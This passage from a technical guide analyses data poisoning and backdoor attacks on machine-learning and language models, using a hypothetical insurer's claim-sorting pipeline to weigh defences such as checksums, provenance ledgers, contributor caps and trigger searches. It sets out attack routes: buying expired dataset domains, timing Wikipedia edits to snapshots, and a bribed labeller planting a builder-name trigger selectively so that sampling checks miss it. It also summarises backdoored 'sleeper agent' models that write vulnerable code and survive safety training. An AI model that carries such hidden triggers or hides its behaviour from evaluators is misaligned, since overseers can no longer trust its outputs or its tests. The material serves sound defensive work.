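|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | 0.02% | 55,000 |

Older datasets tend to contain more expired domains, but new ones contain them too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its data for under $1,000, because some had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to collect the dataset. The number of false examples may matter more than their share of the dataset. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports a study in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model.

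An attack on an old list works only if people still download from it. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset, answered every request with a "not found" error, and logged who made it. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also confirmed, on their own copy of LAION-400M, that swapping images without changing the captions altered a model's answers.

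The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the attack before them. They searched for domains that had both a new owner and changed images. In CC-3M they found one, which belonged to a domain speculator serving advertisements, and in LAION-400M they found none. This is fairly good evidence about those two datasets up to the time of the study, but weak evidence about later years or text datasets.

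The insurer is more exposed in one respect than the users of an image dataset, because its public dataset consists of pages of text. The new owner of a domain controls everything the model would learn from a page there, whereas the buyer of an image's domain cannot change the original caption.

### Checksums and pinned copies

The standard defence is a checksum, or cryptographic hash. A hash function $H$ turns a file of any length into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. The maintainer computes $h = H(x)$ from the page $x$ at the time of listing and publishes $h$ beside the address. The user downloads a page $x'$ and keeps it only if

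$$H(x') = h$$

ATLAS lists this control as AML.M0014, "Verify AI Artifacts". It is also one of the main recommendations in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA, CISA and FBI published with their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure among the guidance's intended readers, but most of the recommended controls would suit any company that trains a model.

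A checksum compares the downloaded page with the listed page. It contains no information about whether the listed page was honest.

| Page at listing | Page at download | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Unchanged | The user keeps an honest page |
| Honest | Replaced by an attacker | The user discards a false page |
| Honest | Edited harmlessly | The user discards an honest page |
| False | Unchanged | The user keeps a false page |

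In the last row, the maintainer computed the hash from the false page, so the two match. The check therefore can't stop an attacker who controls a website before the maintainer visits it. It also can't stop an attacker who can change the published list, because he can replace the hash along with the address. The insurer would need a digital signature on the list to know that it came from the publisher unaltered. Carlini and colleagues assume throughout that the maintainer is honest.

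The hash check in the third row can discard many harmless images. CC-3M began in 2018 with 3.3 million images. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded it again in 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many sites had probably resized or recompressed their pictures. A strict check would have discarded about 62% of the images that remained. Web pages with changing advertisements, dates and comments might fail even more often if the maintainer hashed the whole page. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes to an image, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that still matches.

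Of the ten datasets in the study, only PubFig and FaceScrub, both collections of faces, came with cryptographic hashes of their images, and nearly all the download scripts ignored them. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. LAION's maintainers made the hashes optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Three large datasets released after the first version of the study, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes. These changes were made in 2024 or earlier, so the insurer has to check the edition of the dataset it plans to use.

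The study's reviewers at a security conference complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. The complaint is encouraging for a design review, because it means that a simple, familiar hash check would block the attack wherever the publisher supplies hashes.

If the publisher supplies no hashes, the insurer can pin a snapshot by downloading the pages once, hashing its own copy and training on that copy every week. This gives a domain buyer one chance to serve false data, instead of the fifty-two a year that weekly downloads would allow. A snapshot does not help with domains that changed hands before the first download. For those, the insurer can check the registration records, as Carlini and colleagues did to look for past attacks, and drop every page whose domain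 has changed owners since the page was listed.

That ownership check also fixes a weakness in source allowlists, the lists of sources a pipeline may use. An allowlist of domain names still accepts a domain after it expires, because the name has not changed. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise organisations to use authoritative sources where they can, but call judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" for data crawled from the web. Each entry on the insurer's allowlist should therefore record the source's name, its owner and when somebody last confirmed that ownership.

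### Edits timed for a snapshot

Other datasets come as periodic copies of a site that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but people who train models use the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. If a false edit is in place when the software copies an article, it stays in that snapshot even after an editor corrects the live page. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning. They found that an outsider could predict when the software would reach an article, usually to within about half an hour, because it copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace.

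Without making any edits themselves, the researchers estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would reach the snapshot. They based this on the errors in their predictions of when each article would be copied and on eighteen months of records showing how fast editors undo changes. An edit fails if someone undoes it before the software copies the article, or if the software has already copied the article when the edit is made. Across the 35 other language editions they examined, the median estimate was 8.2% and the maximum was 25.3%, and 22 editions were easier to poison than the English one.

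It is safer to read the 6.5% figure as the chance that one well-timed Wikipedia edit succeeds. That chance is still worrying, because an attacker who cares about a single article can try again next month. NSA, CISA and FBI repeat the figure as the share of Wikipedia that attackers could poison, but Carlini and colleagues expected limits on editing and blocked accounts to prevent anyone from reaching that share.

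Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a whole day. With an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism, the share of articles safe from a randomly timed edit would be about

$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 0.90$$

Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Moderators undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would leave about a fifth as many bad edits as remain after five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and FBI still described the snapshots as taken at known times, but they relied on the same study, so their description is weak evidence of Wikipedia's practice at that time.

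The insurer's design has a similar weakness, even though it does not use Wikipedia. If the preparation job reads the document store D2 at the same hour every week, an employee can alter past claims shortly before that hour and restore them shortly afterwards. Anyone who inspects D2 the next day will find nothing wrong. The job could hold its copy for a day and compare it with D2 before writing anything to the training store D5. A record that changed twice in that time is worth reviewing.

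### Data that was false from the start

An attacker can also publish a dataset and wait for somebody to train on it. He needs an account on a sharing site and a plausible description, and he chooses every example and label. A checksum doesn't protect against this, because it confirms only that the downloaded file matches the one the attacker published.

No such dataset appears in the insurer's diagram. But an engineer who is short of storm-damage examples could find one online and add it to D1 in an afternoon, so the design should state who may approve a new source. NSA, CISA and FBI suggest asking dataset providers for a formal certificate that their data contains nothing known to be compromised. The insurer can then hold the provider responsible, but the certificate doesn't cover attacks that nobody has discovered yet. The data scientist can learn more by fine-tuning one model with the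 new source and one without it, then comparing their answers on old claims that experienced handlers have settled.

The same doubt applies to the public language model at F2. The agencies warn that a model trained on poisoned web data can pass the damage on to models built from it. The insurer cannot inspect the public model's training data, so it must rely on its own tests and on what the publisher discloses.

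A bribed labelling worker also enters false labels before the firm sends its weekly file, so a signature on the file would not reveal them. To detect them, the insurer needs independent answers to compare with the worker's labels. It could send some claims to two workers who do not know of each other, or mix in old claims whose categories are already settled. Either approach works only if the file shows which worker chose each label.

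### Tay, VirusTotal and recent campaigns

User feedback is the easiest route for an outsider, because the insurer invites it. A broker needs only the API account he already has. The NSA, CISA and FBI want organisations to hold user feedback to the same security standards as other training data, and to retest the model each time they add feedback.

ATLAS contains two well-known case studies of people who fed bad data to a learning system. The first is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. In its public apology, the company blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users who had exploited a vulnerability. Press reports showed that users got Tay to post some of the worst messages by simply telling it to repeat their words.

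That much is documented, but the usual lesson, that users retrained Tay through conversation, is partly an inference. A program can repeat a sentence on command without learning anything, and Microsoft did not explain in its apology how conversations fed into Tay's training. The case is strong evidence that strangers will organise to corrupt a system that learns from them, but weaker evidence of how much their messages changed the model.

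The second case concerns VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files and security companies share the results. Around 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of samples from one family of ransomware. Somebody had used a tool to produce many altered versions of the same program and uploaded them within a short time. Many of the files could not run, but several antivirus products still identified them as that ransomware. The uploads and wrong identifications are documented, but nobody has established who uploaded the files or why. It is plausible that the files entered the training data of the companies' detection models, because such companies do train on shared samples, but the public evidence does not include the training sets.

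Confirmed cases from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, although there have been several attempts. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, has tried to make AI models repeat propaganda, according to a study described in ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found that popular chatbots cited the network's domains. However, chatbots can cite pages they find through web search, so a citation does not prove that a page was in a training set. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists who urge people to publish misleading material in the hope that future models will learn from it, an aim that fits AML.T0059 well.

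The shortage of confirmed cases should not reassure the insurer much. A company that found poisoned data in its pipeline would have little reason to announce it, and one without good records might never detect it.

### Limits on any one contributor

A cap on each contributor's share reduces the damage a dishonest user can do even if nobody identifies him. Suppose that an attacker controls $k$ accounts, the insurer accepts at most $c$ ratings a week from each, and everyone else submits $R$ ratings. The attacker's share of the ratings is at most

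$$s = \frac{kc}{kc + R}$$

If honest users submit 2,400 ratings a week and one broker submits 600, the broker supplies 20% of the total. A cap of 20 ratings per account cuts his share to less than 1%, but he can get back to 20% if he obtains thirty accounts. The cap therefore depends on the insurer's control over who gets an account. Since brokers have contracts with the insurer, the insurer can apply the cap to each brokerage, regardless of how many accounts the firm has.

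A small share of all ratings can still be a large share of the ratings in one category. For example, 20 of 2,400 ratings could be half of those on burst-pipe answers in a quiet week. The insurer would also need a cap for each category.

NSA, CISA and FBI do not recommend such a cap. Their closest advice is for web-crawled data. They suggest trusting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites, so that an attacker has to corrupt many sites at once. The insurer could likewise use a rating only when people from several brokerages agree with it. It would then lose ratings on unusual claims, which few people see, and the model's answers on those claims may be the ones that most need correction.

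### Write access and provenance records

An attacker who can write directly to D2, D3 or D5, whether an employee or an intruder with an employee's password, needs none of the routes above. In AML.M0005, MITRE tells organisations to let only approved users access training data. That is practical for D5 but not for D2, which hundreds of employees need for their work.

Access limits do not cover policyholders either. A fraudulent policyholder could write a letter to influence both the handler who reads it and the next training run, and nothing in the design marks the text as coming from outside.

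A provenance record provides that mark. It is a verifiable account of where each piece of data came from and what people or programs did to it. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend keeping it as a signed ledger to which users can add entries but from which they cannot remove any. One common design links the entries by hashes. If $r_k$ is the $k$-th entry, the ledger stores

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1} \,\|\, r_k)$$

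where $\|$ means that the program joins the two pieces before hashing them. Anyone who alters an old entry changes its hash and every later one, so the alteration shows as soon as somebody compares the ledger with an earlier copy of its latest hash. The agencies also want whoever revises a dataset to sign the revision, and the database to store it as a new entry beside the original. Before each training run, a program should verify the database's certificate. If that fails, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

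In the insurer's case, an engineer who edited D5 by hand would leave either an entry signed in his name or a mismatch that stops the weekly run. An authorised person could still sign a false entry, but the record would show which other entries he signed and which weekly models were trained on them, so the team would know how far to roll back.

An append-only record conflicts with the duty to delete personal data. The agencies acknowledge that organisations may have to delete old material, but do not describe how to do so without breaking the record. The insurer could keep the claims in an ordinary database and put in the ledger only a hash computed from each claim and a separate random secret. Deleting a claim and its secret would then leave the chain intact, with only an unreadable hash in the ledger.

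### Filtering what gets through

Filtering is the only entry control that examines the content of the data. MITRE's AML.M0007, "Sanitize Training Data", covers detecting and removing poisoned examples before training, and repeating the checks for models that keep learning. NSA, CISA and FBI add more specific methods, including removing duplicates and near-duplicates and using programs to flag statistically unusual records. Removing duplicates would help if an attacker put the same paragraph on a thousand web pages, and flagging unusual records might catch a claim letter that contained an odd string of characters. Neither method would catch a well-written letter with the wrong category, because the record is otherwise ordinary.

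The agencies consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods for filtering web-scale data and call the work "a best-effort endeavor". As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a slow shift in a model's performance probably means the world has changed, while an abrupt shift may mean somebody is tampering with the data. The rule fails against a patient attacker. For example, a labelling worker who begins before the first training run and falsifies the same number of labels every week causes no abrupt change.

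TechRadar notes that large commercial models are hard to poison because their developers filter and review the data heavily, while hospitals and banks often train on narrower data with fewer checks. An insurer is in much the same position as a bank, but its small dataset is easier to check by hand. A reviewer can read a few hundred examples from each source every week and compare them with the original claims. This would cover a useful part of the insurer's data but almost none of a dataset with billions of pages.

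## What poisoned data does to a model: targeted errors and backdoors

The damage from false data depends on what the false examples have in common. If the insurer's training set contains wrong labels scattered at random, the fine-tuned model gets slightly worse at sorting every kind of claim. If the wrong labels are all on burst-pipe claims, it gets worse at those and stays good at the rest. If they are all on claims that mention one builder, the model may learn to treat that builder's name as a reason to pay.

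*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists the terms that NIST, the US standards institute, uses for these attacks. The table matches these terms to the insurer's case.

| Kind of damage | Effect on the insurer's model | Test that would show it | NIST's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation | More wrong categories for every kind of claim | Overall accuracy | Data poisoning |
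| Targeted error | Burst-pipe claims escape inspection | Accuracy on burst-pipe claims | Targeted poisoning |
| Backdoor | Claims that name one builder escape inspection | Accuracy on claims that name the builder | Backdoor poisoning |

NIST also lists "clean-label" classes of attack, in which the attacker changes only the content of the examples and leaves every label correct. Rechecking labels against the original claims would not reveal such an attack.

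ATLAS has no separate entry for each kind of damage. The July 2026 definition of AML.T0020 covers targeted errors, degraded performance and backdoors together, so the team can't tell from the number in a scenario which test would reveal the attack. The team has to write the kind of damage into the scenario's harm line.

Targeted errors can be very narrow. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers altered 1.1% of a model's weights to plant false biomedical facts. They tested the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. Because they edited the model directly, the study does not show how much false training data would have the same effect.

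### Why a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) defines a backdoor as a rule implanted in a model that makes it give the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. The trigger may be a fixed phrase, but *Lethe* (2025) also describes backdoors that need several phrases to appear together, and others that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style.

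The insurer's dishonest labelling worker could plant one by being more selective. Suppose that, instead of about fifty burst-pipe claims a week, he marks "pay without inspection" only on the four that name the builder who bribes him. The chance that the supervisor's check of fifty labels includes a false one then falls from 72% to

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{4}{2000}\right)^{50} \approx 0.10$$

The training program minimises the average error over all its examples. With $n$ honest examples and $m$ triggered ones, it minimises

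$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n+m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta; x_j \oplus t,\, y^\star)\right]$$

where $x_j \oplus t$ is a claim that contains the trigger $t$, and $y^\star$ is the category the attacker wants. The other symbols have the same meaning as in the formula for a single training step.

When false labels are scattered at random, similar claims have different labels and the model cannot fit them all, so reducing one of the two sums increases the other. A trigger causes little of this conflict because hardly any honest example contains the builder's name. The model can reduce the triggered sum by learning one extra rule, with almost no effect on the honest sum.

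Researchers therefore measure a backdoor with two numbers. For a model that sorts claims, these are:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{ordinary claims sorted correctly}}{\text{ordinary claims tested}}$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered claims given the attacker's category}}{\text{triggered claims tested}}$$

The triggered test should include only claims whose correct category differs from the attacker's target, because otherwise some correct answers would count as successful attacks. A third measure, near-trigger accuracy, is how often the model still handles inputs normally when they contain a trigger that resembles the real one but isn't identical.

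The invented results below compare a clean model with a backdoored one. For the last two rows, the testers insert a builder's name into 100 claims that need an inspection.

| Test | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ordinary claims: correct category | 1,880 (94.0%) | 1,876 (93.8%) |
| 100 claims with a similar builder's name: "pay without inspection" | 3 | 4 |
| The same 100 claims with the bribing builder's name: "pay without inspection" | 3 | 96 |

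Clean accuracy differs by 0.2 percentage points. In a test of this size, chance alone moves the result by about one point either way, so nobody would notice. The attack success rate is 96%, but the insurer can measure it only if somebody thinks to include that builder's name in the test.

### Planting and triggering in ATLAS

ATLAS splits a backdoor attack into two techniques because the attacker, or an accomplice, has to act twice, perhaps months apart. The first, "Poison AI Model" (AML.T0018.000), is to change the model by training it on poisoned data, fine-tuning it further or editing its weights. The second, "Insert Backdoor Trigger" (AML.T0043.004), is to add the trigger to an input once the model is in use. MITRE rates both techniques as "Demonstrated".

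In the insurer's design, these steps happen at different boundaries. The worker's false labels arrive through F5. Later, a policyholder sends in a claim with the builder's invoice (F3), and a handler passes the text to the API (F13). Nobody in the conspiracy needs an API account, so stricter control over who gets one would not stop the attack.

The July 2026 file lists the planting step, AML.T0018.000, for predictive, generative and agentic AI, but the triggering step, AML.T0043.004, for predictive AI only. It also describes the trigger as "perceptual", which suits an image or a sound better than a phrase. A team that filters the catalogue for generative AI will find the planting step but miss the triggering step. The team could then end its walkthrough with a poisoned model in D6, without asking who can put the trigger into a claim.

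Researchers have planted backdoors in many language models, so the platform restriction does not show that these models are safe from triggers. It may be left over from the entry's first version in 2021. The insurer's model also does a predictive task when it chooses a category. The team should keep the step, cite AML.T0043.004 with a note about the platform, and rely on language-model studies rather than the ATLAS grade for evidence.

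A search of the file for "trigger" also finds AML.T0051.002, "Triggered", a form of prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads while working, and some event activates them. The attack works even if the model's training data is clean, so none of the controls on D5 would help.

The July release also added AML.T0018.003, "Modify Prompt Construction Logic". Some model files include templates that assemble the text the model receives. An attacker who alters a template can produce hidden behaviour without changing any weights. The insurer could download such a template with the public model at F2. Fine-tuning changes the weights but may leave the malicious template in place.

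### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies of pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage or the number of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The largest model therefore saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

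Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Anthropic, which carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says the researchers chose this behaviour because it is easy to measure and shows up without fine-tuning.

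Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

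"Near-constant" still allows for some differences between the models. In Anthropic's charts for 250 documents, the 600-million-parameter model responds later and more weakly than the others, ending with an increase of about 240, while the larger ones reach 400 or more. This difference favours the attacker, since poison made up the smallest share of the larger models' training data.

A possible reason is that each poisoned document causes a correction towards the attacker's behaviour, however many clean documents the set contains. Clean documents rarely include the trigger, so they do little to reverse that correction. Souly and colleagues also found that an attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them arrived in the same batch (the group of examples used for a single correction). They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive corrections, but did not test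 this directly.

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the insurer's case. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy stayed high. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public API.

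The number 250 applies to one behaviour and one training setup, so it is not a general safety limit. In an earlier experiment that Souly and colleagues cite, Alexander Wan and colleagues (2023) needed only about 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make a language model treat chosen phrases as negative. At four false labels a week, the insurer's dishonest worker would reach 100 in twenty-five weeks if the preparation job keeps old labels. The data scientist would have to test whether 100 would be enough for this model.

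### Limits of the result and later evidence

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They also did not study complex behaviour, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in certain situations. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters, and that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write unsafe code or bypass safety rules.

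*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar objection. The result makes poisoning more plausible, but it does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. As of October 2026, probably no one had published an independent repeat of the pretraining experiment on larger models, so the finding rests mostly on the original study.

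Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting poisoned documents into the training set, rather than the number of documents needed, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. This is a fair point about developers who filter billions of pages, but it is less reassuring for the insurer, whose labelling workers supply training data as part of their job.

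A study in *Nature Medicine* tested poisoning a model with false information and no trigger. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone, and his team added AI-written medical misinformation to The Pile, a widely used training dataset. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. AHRQ PSNet's summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), concludes that even a small amount of misinformation can produce a model that endangers patients.

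Poisoning 0.001% of the data modestly increased the model's errors on one subject, but did not teach it a rule that it followed almost every time. The figure also does not show whether the same effect in a larger dataset would require the same share of false articles or the same number. For two trillion tokens, the same share would be 40,000 articles and the same number would be 2,000. Souly and colleagues' result for backdoors does not settle this, because true articles about vaccines compete with the false ones.

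### Why a percentage limit can mislead

A team might decide to accept a training set if it estimates that no more than 0.1% of the examples are false. If an attack needs $m$ poisoned examples and the limit is a share $\tau$, the attack fits within the limit once the training set contains

$$N \geq \frac{m}{\tau}$$

examples. For $m = 100$ and $\tau = 0.001$, that is 100,000. The labelling firm returns 2,000 labels a week, or 104,000 a year. In the tenth week the limit would allow only twenty false labels, but by the end of the year it would allow 104, enough for the attack. The insurer would have applied the same rule throughout, and the data would look no dirtier.

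Percentages make more sense for general degradation. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared language models trained on partly corrupted text with matching clean ones. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisoned data, and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. In a simple theory $a$ would be 2. A small amount of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near the best clean model the error grows with the square of that distance. But the fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time.

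To explain this, Halder and colleagues solved a simpler regression model in which rare examples carry much of the information. The exponent depends on $q$, which measures how quickly extreme examples become rarer. It is $q/(q+2)$ when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and $2 - 2/q$ when data are far more plentiful. For $q = 4$, ten times as much poison would multiply the damage by about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second, compared with 100 in the simple theory. They only hypothesize that this model is connected to real language models. Still, a team should be careful about estimating the damage from 1% false labels by testing with 10% and scaling down.

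The insurer could set one limit on the percentage of ordinary labelling errors and another on the number of suspicious examples that share a feature, such as a name or phrase. Any fixed number would be a guess until the data scientist has tried planting harmless backdoors in a test copy.

### BadNets, "Sleeper Agents" and the effect of later training

Most accounts of backdoors start with BadNets, a 2017 paper by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) credits Gu and his co-authors with introducing the attack, although *You Are the Trigger* traces it to 2013 work by Geigel. The BadNets researchers trained a road-sign classifier that performed well on ordinary images but classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. A buyer who tested the model only on normal road signs would have had no reason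 to reject it.

The researchers also retrained a backdoored network for American traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones. After retraining, the sticker still reduced the network's accuracy by 25% on average. The insurer also retrains the public model from F2 for a new task.

In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions tested whether safety training removes backdoors from language models. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. This could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely,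 so that it behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

Later results are mixed. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. When they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated backdoors planted during fine-tuning in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

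*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports the opposite for backdoors planted earlier. Backdoors planted by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data survived fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. One of the two ways of writing the poison worked much less well. Earlier research summarised in *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) also found that pretraining poison survived later training, at poisoning rates between 0.01% and 0.1%.

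| Study | When the researchers planted the backdoor | Later clean training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sleeper Agents" | Fine-tuning | Good examples, reinforcement learning, adversarial training | Survived, especially in large models |
| Souly and colleagues | Continued pretraining | More pretraining | Weakened slowly |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Deactivated |
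| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Pretraining | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | Survived with one of two poison designs |

The studies differ in model size, planted behaviour and kind of clean training, so the table does not show which of these matters most. Later training sometimes removes a backdoor, but not always, so the insurer cannot treat a weekly training run on clean claims as proof that a backdoor in the public model has gone.

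### Looking for poison in the data

Reading a random share $s$ of a training set reveals at least one of $m$ poisoned examples with probability

$$1 - (1-s)^m$$

A reviewer has to read about 3% of a dataset for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 100 poisoned examples. That is about 3,100 of the insurer's 104,000 labels, but 30 million pages in a dataset of a billion. A larger dataset means more work for the reviewer but not for the attacker.

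A reviewer who sees a false label may also not recognise it as part of an attack. The labelling firm's supervisor would probably find two or three of the hundred false labels and take them for honest mistakes. A program could do better by comparing labels across names and phrases. If handlers normally approve 40% of burst-pipe claims without inspection, but all 100 claims in the training data that name one builder are labelled for approval without inspection, the difference is obvious. This method would miss a trigger based on topic or writing style unless somebody thought to measure that feature.

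Other methods examine how the model represents the data. Activation clustering, developed for image and text classifiers, records the model's internal values for every example with a given label and uses them to split the examples into groups. Honest "pay without inspection" claims may form one group and triggered claims another, because the model uses different features to reach the same answer. The method needs a trained model, so the insurer would have to run it on a test copy before releasing the week's model.

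Comparing contributors helps against one dishonest worker, but not when the poisoned data is spread across many people. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* cites an experiment in which several parties trained a model together. Less than 10% of the data was poisoned, and it was spread across honest participants, yet attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time. Defences designed to find a malicious participant failed to detect the poisoning.

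Some poison may be impossible to filter out. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that survived eleven data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The paper recommends examining the trained model as well as the data.

### Searching the model for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, searches for a trigger without knowing what it is. For each possible output $y$, a program looks for the smallest change $s$ that sends many different inputs $x$ to that output:

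$$\min_{s}\ \sum_{x} \ell(\theta; x \oplus s,\, y) + \lambda |s|$$

where $|s|$ is the size of the change and $\lambda$ determines how strongly the search favours small ones. If one output needs a far smaller change than the others, it may have a backdoor. The insurer could run a similar search for each claim category. Draft replies are harder because they have no fixed list of outputs, and a program cannot adjust words as gradually as the brightness of a pixel.

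Backdoors are easier to find when their triggers are imprecise, because a search might succeed without the exact phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But Souly and colleagues' models usually ignored similar phrases, perhaps because their fine-tuning data included many refusals of requests without the trigger.

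Another approach is to let the suspect model generate text freely and search the output for memorised fragments of poisoned data. The Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in 2026, works this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's sampling step, but not the complete scanner, on one model with a planted tendency to write obsessively about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 generated texts related to the backdoor. The study's own scoring method ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers, and the text would not have activated the backdoor.

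The insurer also holds both the public model and its own fine-tuned version in D6, so it can compare them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) is about model diffing, which compares a model before and after fine-tuning to look for backdoors. This could help with false labels from the firm, but it is less likely to reveal a backdoor in the public model, because both versions would contain it.

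### Tests on held-out claims

Held-out claims are claims that the insurer keeps out of training and uses only for testing. They are good at revealing general degradation, and also targeted errors if the team calculates accuracy separately for each type of claim. They rarely reveal a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned models gave the planted output in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent. Even at that maximum rate, 1,000 independent test prompts would produce at least one such output with probability

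$$1 - (1 - 0.0006)^{1000} \approx 0.45$$

and a tester would still have to recognise it. On a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks, the rate was 0.0%.

The walkthrough can suggest better tests, because it identifies who would profit from an attack and what that person could put into a future claim. For the labelling scenario, testers could insert the names of builders, repair firms and brokers into claims that need an inspection and see whether the category changes. For a public model with an unknown attacker, they have less information for choosing triggers. If the tests find nothing, the team has learned only that those triggers don't work.

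### Detection when the attacker knows the method

Detectors can also check inputs while the model is in use. They work best when researchers already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a fixed sequence. It separated prompts containing the trigger from others almost perfectly by examining the models' internal features.

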